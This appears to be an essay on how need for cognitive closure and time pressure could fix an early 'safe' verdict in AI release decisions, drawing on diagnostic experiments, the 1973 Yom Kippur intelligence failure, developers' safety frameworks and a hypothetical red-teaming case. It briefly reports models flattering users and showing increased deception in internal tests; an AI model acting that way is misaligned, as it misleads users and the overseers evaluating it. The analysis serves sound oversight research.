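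The second experiment also examined why time pressure reduced accuracy. Hurried residents reported more stress and recalled considering fewer plausible alternatives, 0.37 per case compared with 0.51. ALQahtani concludes that both contributed to the lower accuracy. The evidence for that link is limited, because she measured stress and alternatives after the diagnoses and couldn't include accuracy in the statistical model.

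The experiments also do not show that the residents closed their minds. The instructions asked them to imagine a crowded emergency room and to diagnose as many patients as they could, so it was sensible to work faster. Per minute of work, the hurried residents scored about the same as the others in the first experiment and considerably more in the second.

Other researchers have found no harm from speed. In 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues asked one group of residents to diagnose 20 cases as quickly as possible without making errors, and another to be slow and careful. The careful group took longer but was not significantly more accurate. In 2015, Sandra Monteiro and colleagues also found that working fast didn't significantly reduce accuracy. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* gives their sample as 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors.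 The emergency physicians were more accurate than the less experienced doctors.

These studies may differ because being asked to work quickly isn't the same as being told repeatedly that one is falling behind. The cases may also have differed in difficulty.

*Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* (Monick and Zhang, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that used a real time limit. Thirty-nine emergency physicians read a case of pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, and gave their three most likely diagnoses. Some had 62 seconds to read the case, with a countdown on the screen. The limit had no significant effect on whether they named the embolism.

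Among the 32 physicians who did name embolism, though, those under time pressure were more likely to put it first. This could reflect seizing on the most striking possibility, but it could also be good emergency medicine, since an embolism can kill quickly and a doctor with little time should deal with it first. The odds of putting it first were 13 times as high under time pressure, but this estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 121.

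Time pressure did more harm when people had to find information for themselves. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), participants answered clinical questions on their own and then again using a system for searching the medical literature. Those under low time pressure improved from 36% correct to 65%, while those under high time pressure improved only from 31% to 41%. The hurried participants may not have had time to find and read the right article. This matters for release decisions because a safety team has to run many of its tests before it has any results to weigh.

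Quick judgments are not necessarily worse than slow ones. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, timed 117 residents and found that they took an average of 115 seconds to reach correct diagnoses and 129 seconds to reach wrong ones. The residents were not being rushed, so the correct diagnoses were probably faster because easy cases take less time. Speed is therefore a poor sign that someone stopped thinking too soon.

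Loss of attention doesn't always measurably reduce accuracy either. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (2022) reports three experiments in which interruptions did not measurably harm diagnosis. In one, the researchers also put 30 residents under time pressure, expecting it to make interruptions more harmful. With so few participants, that experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

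Feeling rushed probably makes doctors less accurate in some conditions, particularly when the pressure is stressful or they have to search for information, but the effect isn't reliable enough to assume that any hurried diagnosis is a poor one. None of these experiments recorded a doctor's first diagnosis, gave her contrary evidence and asked her again, so the Swedish experiment with the late witness is a better test of freezing than any of them.

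### Nurses' confidence in easy and hard cases

Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, used a more realistic setting, a mock hospital room with a computerized patient simulator and a monitor showing vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. In 25 scenarios taken from real patients, 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students judged whether the patient was at risk of a critical event, such as death or a move to intensive care. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

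Yang and colleagues allowed nurses 20 seconds for each of the first 12 scenarios and set no limit for the other 13. Time pressure had no overall effect on accuracy or confidence, but it raised the nurses' confidence in easy cases and lowered it in hard ones.

A case counted as easy if the vital signs pointed to what later happened to the real patient, and as hard if they didn't. The nurses tended to be underconfident about easy cases and overconfident about hard ones, so both changes were in the right direction. This doesn't fit a general rule that hurried people become too sure of themselves. Perhaps a nurse with 20 seconds feels surer when a familiar pattern stands out, and less sure when she would have liked to look again.

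The comparison has a serious weakness because the hurried scenarios always came first. By the second half, the nurses were more practiced and might also have been tired, and either could have hidden an effect of time pressure. Twenty seconds also may not have felt very short to them. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that critical care nurses make a judgment or decision every 30 seconds.

### What expertise protects against

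Experience made the nurses more confident but not more accurate. The experienced nurses and the students both got about 74% of their judgments right, but average confidence was 80 among the experienced nurses and 73 among the students. A manager who relied on the most confident person would tend to choose an experienced nurse without getting more accurate judgments.

Staal and colleagues found a similar pattern among residents. Individual residents were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, but differences in average confidence between residents explained only about 3% of the differences in their accuracy. Asking a tester which of her own conclusions she trusts least would be more useful than asking which tester is most certain.

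Expertise seems to help more with thinking of alternatives. Dando and Ormerod (2017) studied the decision logs that British detectives must keep during investigations. Experienced officers recorded more hypotheses early on and moved between hypotheses both early and late. Less experienced officers tended to follow one line of inquiry throughout. The logs come from real cases, but officers may have been selective about what they wrote down, and senior officers may get different cases.

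Training may matter more than years of service. In Fahsing and Ask's experiment, the accredited English detectives did far better than English novices, but experienced Norwegian detectives did no better than Norwegian novices. England trained and accredited detectives through a national system, while Norwegian detectives learned mostly on the job. The Norwegian novices had a degree in policing. Fahsing and Ask couldn't assign officers to countries or careers, so the English system may also have selected unusually able people.

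Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007) asked 38 Dutch crime analysts to review two cases. Half of the analysts first learned of an interpretation that was plausible but not the most likely, and they were more inclined to favour it than the others were. Analysts with about seven years' experience were as susceptible as those with seven months. For the same reason, an outside reviewer of an AI model's test results might do better to form her own view before hearing the developer's.

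All four groups in Fahsing and Ask's experiment, including the best-trained detectives, favoured explanations that involved a crime, although nothing in the files made a crime more likely than an accident, an illness or a suicide. In the case of a missing Kurdish girl, the accredited English detectives thought of fewer than half of the innocent explanations on the experts' list. They had 30 minutes for each case and no instruction to hurry.

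## A historical case: Israeli intelligence before the 1973 war

The detectives and doctors in those experiments judged test cases, mostly within an hour, but in the autumn of 1973 Israeli intelligence officers had weeks to judge whether Egypt and Syria were about to attack. They thought an attack was unlikely until the early hours of 6 October, the holy day of Yom Kippur, and both armies attacked that afternoon. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

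*Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski, 2003) is the best-known attempt to explain a real failure by the need for closure. Kruglanski and Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, argue that major figures in Israeli intelligence had a high need for closure. They suggest this may have led analysts to freeze on the accepted view that an attack was unlikely and disregard signs that one was coming.

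### An assumption that went out of date

Israel kept a small regular army and relied on reservists, so it needed enough warning of a war to call them up. Military Intelligence, directed by Major-General Eli Zeira, was responsible for providing that warning. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, found that Zeira had promised the army enough notice and that the army had based its defence plans on this promise. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute assurance.

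Zeira's analysts assumed that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not start an all-out war without Egypt. These assumptions became known as "the conception". Egypt still lacked the necessary aircraft and missiles, so the analysts concluded that neither country would attack.

This had been a reasonable view of Egyptian policy, and good sources supported it. But during 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a smaller war. His army would cross the Suez Canal, protected by anti-aircraft missiles, and retake some of the land Israel had captured in 1967. He hoped this would lead to negotiations, and he didn't need long-range bombers to do it. Military Intelligence missed the change, so it was still relying on an obsolete assumption when the warnings of 1973 arrived.

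| Date in 1973 | What happened | How Military Intelligence responded |
|---|---|---|
| From 13 September | Israel shot down 12 Syrian aircraft, and Syria massed troops near the Golan Heights | It thought Syria feared an Israeli attack |
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan came secretly to warn the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir | It kept its estimate |
| September and early October | Egypt massed forces along the canal | It thought Egypt was holding an exercise, as in earlier years |
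| Night of 4–5 October | The families of Soviet advisers left Syria | Zeira was troubled and had no clear explanation |
| 5 October | Egyptian and Syrian forces stood at the fronts in unprecedented numbers | It called the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low" |
| Night of 5–6 October | An Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war was coming | At about 4.30 a.m., Zeira gave notice of an attack at 6 p.m. |

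The attack came at about 2 p.m., four hours earlier than the army expected.

Some of these warnings were less striking at the time than they look now. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Hussein had already met Israeli officials in May and August and told them that the situation in the region couldn't last, so his September visit may have seemed like a repeat of those warnings. But the analysts needed a separate explanation for each sign, while a joint attack would have explained all three. They supposed that Syria was afraid, that Egypt was training, and that the Soviet families had left for some unknown reason.

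Zeira could also have checked his estimate with Israel's secret listening devices in Egypt, which the country's leaders regarded as insurance against a surprise attack. He told the Agranat Commission that he had counted on such sources to show him if his analysts were wrong. According to several scholars and former officers, he refused to turn the devices on until a few days before the war, and then ran them for only a few hours, because he thought an attack unlikely and didn't want to risk losing them. Zeira disputed this account. If it is right, he used his estimate as a reason not to test it, which is better evidence of freezing than a misreading of ambiguous troop movements would be.

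### Inferring a motive from the record

Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski could not measure Zeira's need for closure with a questionnaire, so they inferred it from evidence of his behavior. Former colleagues remembered him as impatient with long, open discussions. They remembered Yona Bendman, who headed the Egyptian branch of the research department, as unwilling to let anyone change a word he had written. Zeira told the inquiry that the best help he could give the chief of staff was a clear, sharp estimate, even though any mistake would then be clear and sharp too.

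The Agranat Commission had similarly found Zeira highly self-confident, inclined to make unqualified decisions, and ready to act as the final arbiter on intelligence. But it also found that he had outstanding intellectual ability, which could explain his decisiveness just as well as a dislike of uncertainty would. He may also have given clear answers because he thought that was his job.

Everyone who described these men after the war knew how it had begun. If Egypt had sent its troops home, the same colleagues might have remembered steady officers who refused to panic. It would also be circular to conclude that Zeira had a high need for closure partly because he dismissed warnings, and then use that need to explain why he dismissed them.

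Zeira had been director for only about a year, and the analysts had held the conception since before he arrived. Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, who had led the research department since 1967, testified that he had been willing to reassess the conception from time to time, but the Agranat Commission found that his evaluations never departed from it. Shalev may have been sincere, since Kruglanski assumes that people don't notice themselves freezing. Still, Zeira's personality can't explain why a whole department had held the belief for years. *The Need for Cognitive Closure as an Failure of Intelligence Analysis* (Önder, 2024) keeps the need for closure as the explanation but adds that group dynamics and limited policy options could have triggered it.

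Zeira may also have come to want one particular answer, that there would be no war. Earlier in 1973, Israel had prepared for a war that didn't come, and Zeira had been among those who thought it unlikely. By October he had a reputation for resisting alarmism, and a war would have damaged it.

### Could open-minded analysts have made the same mistake?

Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, attributes the surprise to expectations that had once been realistic but had become outdated. He also thinks the Agranat Commission, with the benefit of hindsight, paid too little attention to the many signs that had pointed away from war.

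Egypt and Syria had planted some of those signs. According to Shlaim, the Arab side welcomed American peace initiatives in September and placed stories in a Lebanese newspaper about the neglect of Soviet equipment near the canal. Syria dug its tanks in, as if to resist an attack. An analyst with no special need for closure could also have believed these were preparations for defence.

False alarms gave analysts another reason to stay calm. In *Strategic Surprise*, Gat (2024) quotes Zeira's defence, in which a red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace. Zeira asks which one you would believe after the blue parrot has been right for thousands of days.

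An analyst who always predicts peace will be right more often than one who always predicts war, but both ignore the evidence. Suppose the chance of war in any given week is 2%, and Egypt always masses troops before a war but also does so in 10% of other weeks. When analysts see massed troops, the chance of war rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%, which they could still reasonably call low. But if Soviet families are ten times as likely to leave just before a war as at other times, their departure raises the chance to about 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a history of false alarms can justify staying calm about a familiar build-up without justifying calm after an unfamiliar sign.

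Even a 17% chance of war might be enough reason to call up reservists. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, makes this point about the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, arguing that officials should have weighed the harm a wrong estimate would do as well as the likelihood of an attack. The Israeli army did this to some extent in 1973. Gat notes that it sent a brigade to the Golan Heights in early October despite the reassuring estimate, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. He credits this and an earlier move of a reserve brigade with saving the Golan.

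Gat also objects more generally to psychological explanations. He lists 13 attempts in the twentieth century to open a war or a major intervention with a surprise attack. All of them succeeded, so differences in leaders' open-mindedness can't explain the outcomes. Barnea replies with examples of successful warnings, such as the Mossad's forecast of the Shah of Iran's fall a year in advance. That forecast didn't concern a surprise attack, so it doesn't contradict Gat's count. But the count only shows that attackers can achieve surprise whether or not their victims are closed-minded. Closed-mindedness could still have made Israel less prepared.

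### One agency and its dissenters

Only Military Intelligence interpreted intelligence reports for the cabinet. Intelligence officers in the navy and in the army's Northern Command suspected that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war, but their assessments didn't reach the country's leaders. The Northern Command's intelligence officer hadn't heard about King Hussein's visit. Shlaim blames the agency's monopoly for much of the dogmatic thinking. When dissenting views have so few ways to reach its leaders, an organization can keep a wrong answer even if nobody in it has an unusually strong need for closure.

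Leaders can also reason sensibly from false information. In *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), a discussion of a later book by Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott, Genevieve Lester writes that Zeira lied to political leaders about not using the listening devices. Leaders who believed the devices were on would have had good reason to be reassured by the lack of warning from them. Bar-Joseph has come to give deliberate acts more weight, and INSS's *Sudden Attack* recounts his argument in another book that failures of warning often begin with conscious actions by intelligence chiefs. Freezing might lead someone to mislead his superiors, but so might ambition or a wish to protect a secret source.

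Bar-Joseph's best reply to these rival explanations is that people who saw similar evidence disagreed. Zeira and Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded the signals intelligence unit, saw much the same mix of real and misleading signs, but only Ben-Porat thought war was likely. Bar-Joseph concludes that they must have differed in how they handled the evidence.

US intelligence was similarly divided. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) acknowledges that the agency also concluded that the Arabs would not attack. The CIA relied heavily on Israeli estimates, so its mistake isn't independent evidence that anyone would have misread the signs. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, believed in September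 that war was imminent. She briefed the CIA on 4 October, but it was sceptical.

These disagreements show that people could draw different conclusions from the evidence, but they don't show that the need for closure made the difference. Ben-Porat collected intelligence, while Zeira had to advise the government and would have been blamed for a costly false alarm. We also remember Ben-Porat because he was right. An officer as closed-minded as Zeira who had frozen on the belief that war was coming would now look far-sighted.

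### Comparing failures with successes

Bar-Joseph and McDermott try to solve part of this problem by pairing failures with later cases from the same war. On 12 October 1973, six days after the surprise, the Mossad warned that Egypt was preparing another offensive. Israeli leaders believed the warning and prepared for the attack. But Jeffrey Friedman points out in the roundtable that leaders probably find it easier to dismiss signs of an attack in peacetime than during a war. A person's usual need for closure is also unlikely to change much in six days, so Bar-Joseph and McDermott need something besides this trait to explain the improvement.

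Another of their pairs has the same difficulty. Stalin ignored warnings of the German invasion in June 1941 but used intelligence well before the battle for Moscow a few months later. Bar-Joseph and McDermott explain his failure partly by a high need for closure and his later success by fear of invalidity, because his first mistake had made him wary of deciding hastily. Joshua Rovner objects in the same discussion that if Stalin had failed again, they could have blamed his personality, and he asks what evidence would count against their theory. McDermott doesn't settle this in her reply, but she accepts that it is hard to judge how much each factor matters and says that many of them probably work together. She says the big surprise of the research was how pervasive narcissism was, a different trait from the need for closure.

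### Weeks of evidence but no deadline

Unlike participants in short experiments, Israel's analysts held on to an early judgment for weeks, through repeated meetings and new reports, even though they were experts and the stakes were enormous. Fear of invalidity should have made them more careful. But a false alarm would also have been a mistake, and calling up the reserves for nothing would have been expensive and embarrassing. Fear of a second false alarm could have made them hold more firmly to the judgment that war was unlikely. A safety tester who has already delayed one launch for nothing may be similarly reluctant to delay another.

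For most of this time, the analysts had no fixed deadline. They didn't know when an attack might come and could revise their estimate at any time. If they froze because of a need for closure, that need came mainly from their dispositions and the demand for clear estimates. The case therefore makes it more plausible that experts can freeze on a serious question, but it isn't evidence that deadlines cause this.

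Historians could test the explanation more fairly with the many Israeli documents that are now public. They could take assessments by several directors and analysts, including some from years when no war followed, and remove the names, dates and outcomes. Raters could score each author's early assessments for signs of a need for closure. The historians could then check whether authors with high scores changed their later estimates less when new reports arrived. Zeira's predecessor, Aharon Yariv, would be a useful comparison because people who knew both men describe him as more open to conflicting assessments.

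## How an early verdict that a model is safe could become fixed

Unlike Israel's analysts, who didn't know when an attack might come, an AI developer usually knows when it hopes to launch, and its staff run safety tests as that date approaches. Nobody seems to have measured the need for closure in people who decide whether to release a model, so it is only a hypothesis that they seize on an early answer and freeze on it, as people did in the experiments. To test it, we need to know where in a real evaluation this could happen and what we would see if a verdict became fixed for some other reason.

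### From first tests to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such process. OpenAI was still using it in November 2026, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included a preparedness assessment. The framework covers capabilities that could help kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI defines a "High" level and a more dangerous "Critical" level. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development.

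Testing begins with automated evaluations, which measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company.

The group may decide that the model has crossed a threshold. If the scores are low enough, it may decide that the model hasn't and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which is slower work such as laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, or red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do something harmful.

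If the model has reached the High level, staff write a second report on how it could cause harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing or finds the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can also delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns.

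Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models. Anthropic analyses a new model separately if it is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, usually learn of the decision afterward.

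### Where seizing and freezing could enter

The automated tests come first and produce a number, which makes them easy to seize on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union, explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. This is reasonable, because answering questions about an attack may be easier than carrying one out. But it means that a low score can end the inquiry early, while a high score leads to more work.

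A low score may also mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who badly wanted an answer would be less likely to ask what the tests had missed.

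Some people will have an impression of the model before they see any test results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes internal from external deployment, so employees may already have used the model in their own work without trouble. First impressions can matter more when the tests don't give a clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

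Suppose the automated tests find nothing concerning on a Monday. Ruth, who is drafting the report, writes that the model does not reach the High level. She means this provisionally. By Thursday, colleagues have planned the remaining work around her sentence, and the company has told customers when the model will be available. Ruth's guess may have crystallized into a belief by then, most likely when she wrote the draft or when the company made its announcement, because each gave people a statement they would have to take back if the verdict changed. But she might have been certain on Monday night, or might still have doubts on Thursday.

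The following Tuesday, a red-teamer named Tom reports that the model carried out most of a serious cyberattack without help. Ruth should ask whether he made a mistake, such as giving the model a hint or misjudging how much of the attack worked. OpenAI tells its staff to consider how robust the methods behind a result are, but Ruth didn't examine Monday's clean results this closely. If she looks for faults only in the result that contradicts her draft, she is probably freezing.

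Ruth might object, for instance, that Tom used a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests and that no customer will get. But OpenAI calls for such a version in these tests, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. Tom is also asking for a delay shortly before a deadline, which is when the scouts in Tel Aviv were least tolerant of dissent.

An early verdict can affect later models too. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes or distils from one it has already judged to be below the High level, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This avoids repeating work, but a mistaken first verdict can carry over to the next model even when nobody is in a hurry.

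### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 10% chance of being unsafe before any tests, and Ruth will halt the release if the chance is above 10% after them. The odds that it is unsafe start at 1 to 9. The clean automated results are five times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, so the odds fall to 1 to 45, or about 2%. Tom's finding is twenty times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, so the odds rise to 20 to 45. That is a probability of 20/65, or about 31%, so Ruth should halt the release.

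Suppose that Ruth has frozen on "safe" and counts only a quarter of Tom's evidence. Strength of evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so counting a quarter of it means taking the fourth root of 20, which is about 2.1. The odds become 2.1 to 45, a probability of about 4.5%. This is below 10%, so she lets the release go ahead.

Tom's finding roughly doubled Ruth's estimate of the danger, so she could honestly tell colleagues that she took it into account. But she would have had to count a little over half of his evidence for her estimate to reach 10%. If she kept counting only a quarter of the evidence, a late finding would have to favour "unsafe" by 625 to 1 to raise her estimate that far.

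If Tom had reported first, the odds would have risen from 1:9 to 20:9, or about 69%. Counting only a quarter of the clean results afterward, Ruth would have ended near 60%. A reviewer who counted everything would still reach 31%. Ruth would therefore release the model or halt it depending on the order in which she received the same facts.

The calculation assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the model is safe. If Tom succeeded at something the automated tests should have caught, his success also makes the clean results weaker evidence of safety. If they are no evidence at all, the chance that the model is unsafe is 69%, so a late finding can deserve more weight than it first seems to.

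Tom may in fact have made a mistake. Suppose a careful check shows that his finding favours "unsafe" by only 2 to 1. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 4.3%, and Ruth should go ahead. She reached nearly the same number by freezing, so an outsider can't tell from her final estimate whether she was closed-minded. It would be more useful to know whether she would have made the same allowance for Tom's mistake if he had reported on Monday.

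### Wanting an answer and wanting to launch

Ruth's need for closure fixes whichever verdict she reaches first, so it can also make her too cautious. Suppose Tom's evidence had favoured "unsafe" by only 4 to 1. Full updating would put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 8%, so the release should go ahead. But if Ruth had heard from him first and then counted only a quarter of the clean results, she would have ended near 23% and halted the release unnecessarily. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that developers sometimes reach an early verdict in this direction.

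The need for closure could still produce many mistaken "safe" verdicts if reassuring results usually came first, as they may, since automated tests come before the slower work that finds subtler problems. But a consistent bias towards "safe", regardless of the order of the evidence, would need another cause. Commercial interest is the obvious candidate, because it gives people a reason to want one particular answer. Anthropic acknowledges that work on its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

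Suppose a colleague of Ruth's, Leo, wants to launch and counts only a quarter of any evidence of danger, whenever it arrives. The same evidence leads to these estimates that the model is unsafe:

| How the reviewer treats evidence | Clean tests first | Red-team finding first |
|---|---|---|
| Counts everything in full | 31% | 31% |
| Ruth: counts a quarter of whatever comes second | 4.5% | 60% |
| Leo: counts a quarter of any evidence of danger | 4.5% | 4.5% |

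When the clean tests come first, Ruth and Leo both make the mistake of releasing the model. Putting the red-teaming first would stop Ruth but not Leo.

The two motives can also combine. Once the company has announced a date, Ruth may also want to launch. If both motives led her to discount Tom's late finding, she might count only a sixteenth of it and end at 2.6%. If the finding had come first, the same two motives would have left her at about 14%, which is enough to halt the release. So the order of testing could matter even in a company with a strong stake in the answer.

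Commercial interest can also lead to a risky release without biasing anyone's beliefs. At OpenAI, the chief executive can accept whatever risk remains. Someone in that position could believe a model has a 31% chance of being unsafe and release it anyway. That could be a terrible decision, but it wouldn't require anyone to dismiss evidence. A company also has commercial reasons to avoid a disaster, although the gains from launching usually come sooner.

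In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a developer that wants badly enough to release a model can always produce a safety case that it finds convincing. Wanting a particular answer could affect a company with a year to decide just as much, so if he is right, extending the deadline would do little good.

### What could keep a verdict open

Fear of being wrong should make people slower to settle on a verdict, and a mistake about a dangerous model could kill people. But delaying a safe model is also a mistake, and the people responsible may find out about it sooner than they would about releasing a dangerous one. In 1973, fear of a second false alarm may have made Israeli intelligence less cautious.

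OpenAI requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. If Ruth had written on Monday that a successful attack in red-teaming would change her mind, she would find it harder to dismiss one on Tuesday. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This may suit people who dislike uncertainty, because they can settle the question by assuming the worst.

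Outside reviewers haven't written the draft or promised customers a date. Anthropic requires formal reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no financial interest in the company, but it requires this review only for some reports. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive has usually approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

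Other outsiders test models before release, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding such work, but that people question the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again may also come to prefer a particular answer, and an evaluator with only a few days may be as rushed as the company's own staff.

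Written thresholds help because people set them before they know the results. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That may be realistic, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever interprets the results.

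A threshold does little good if people can reinterpret it when the results come in. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Ruth and Tom could both believe they were applying this rule correctly.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for some of its internal work. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. Time pressure could still tempt them to call an alert false too soon, but the default if they run out of time is to pause. A release rule could likewise postpone a launch after a serious late finding unless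 reviewers could show that the finding was mistaken.

Developers can also release a model in stages. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one model. The general public got the version with stronger safeguards, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got a version with some of those safeguards lifted. A limited release gives people a definite answer for now and makes it easier to change their minds later. But if nothing goes wrong at first, staff may treat that as further evidence that the model is safe, even if the first users had little reason to attempt anything dangerous. By then the company also has customers who would object to losing access.

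### Companies are not individuals

Most of the experiments tested individuals or small groups of strangers, while many people handle a release verdict. A company itself has no desire for an answer, and people in different departments can want different ones. The advisory group may also include people who have never seen Ruth's draft and so have no attachment to it.

The hypothesis therefore has to be about particular people, such as whoever drafts the report, chairs the group or makes the final decision. A fresh reader can catch their mistakes, but only if the evidence reaches her. Suppose Tom's finding goes through his manager, then Ruth, then the advisory group, and each passes on half the weight it had when it reached them. Only an eighth reaches the chief executive, who would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 3%. That is lower than Ruth's estimate in the earlier calculation,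 although nobody in this chain discounts the evidence as heavily as she did there.

A company could also keep an early verdict even if everyone in it is open-minded. The safety report might be due on Friday, with later findings held for the next version. An employee who finds a problem might not know whom to tell, or might assume that someone else has already reported it. In such cases, psychological studies of closure would be of little use, and the company should change its procedures.

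### What each account predicts

An early "safe" verdict may persist for reasons other than the need for closure or commercial interest. Testers may be too busy to take in late results, or they may sensibly stop looking when more testing isn't worth the time. Company routine may also exclude late findings.

| Explanation | The same results arrive in the opposite order | The company postpones the launch | A late result favours release after an early alarm |
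|---|---|---|---|
| Need for closure | The verdict follows whatever came first | People take late findings more seriously, unless they now want to launch | People discount it |
| Commercial interest | The verdict leans towards release either way | Little changes | People welcome it |
| Too little capacity | Whatever comes last counts for less, because people miss it | Judgment improves once people catch up | People may miss it |
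| Sensible stopping | Order makes no difference to results people have read | People run more tests if they are worth the delay | People give it full weight |
| Company routine | Whatever misses the closing date has to wait | Late findings get in if the closing date moves too | It has to wait as well |

Postponing a launch doesn't distinguish these explanations very well, because several of them predict an improvement. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late and found that the extra time had made them better. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid "rushed elicitation". The evaluations may have improved only because staff had more time to work on their methods, with no change in how much they wanted an answer.

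Reassuring news after an early alarm better distinguishes wanting closure from wanting to launch. Someone who only wants closure would probably look for faults in the news, as Ruth did with Tom's finding, while someone who wants to launch would probably accept it gladly. If people discount late results whether they are reassuring or alarming, asking them to recall those results could help show whether they had frozen on their first verdict or were just too busy to take in the results.

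The explanations also differ on which tests reviewers will criticise. If the cause is the need for closure, reviewers should criticise any test that contradicts their first verdict. If it is commercial interest, they should criticise tests that suggest the model is dangerous, even when those tests come first. If reviewers are just busy, they shouldn't find many faults in any test, because looking for faults takes time.

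## What the public record of AI releases shows

Outsiders can sometimes learn what a developer knew before it decided on a release, what it found out later, and whether it changed its mind. They can't rerun the release with the test results in the opposite order to see whether the decision would change. The table lists some of the better-documented decisions, none of which is a clear case of freezing, with the explanation that seems to fit each one best.

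| Decision | First verdict | Later evidence | What the developer did | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good enough to launch | Users met a model that flattered them | Launched, then withdrew it within days | Too much trust in what users liked |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, summer 2025 | Not public | Not public | Postponed it twice | Reasonable caution |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Possibly too dangerous to release as it was | New safeguards, then worrying behaviour in government tests | Slowed the release, then launched | Reasonable judgment or commercial interest |
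| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Launch planned for October | More deception in internal tests | Cancelled the launch | Reasonable judgment |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | None yet | None yet | Delayed its training | Reasonable caution |

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners.

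In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to do testing that had once taken months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that they had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing faster.

If that tester was right, even an open-minded team would have missed those abilities in one week, so the simplest explanation is a lack of testing capacity. The party is more suggestive of premature judgment, because people who plan a celebration before any tests have begun either expect a favourable verdict or want one, and they can't have based that expectation on the results. But the people who booked the party may have had nothing to do with the tests, and the company could have cancelled it if the tests had gone badly.

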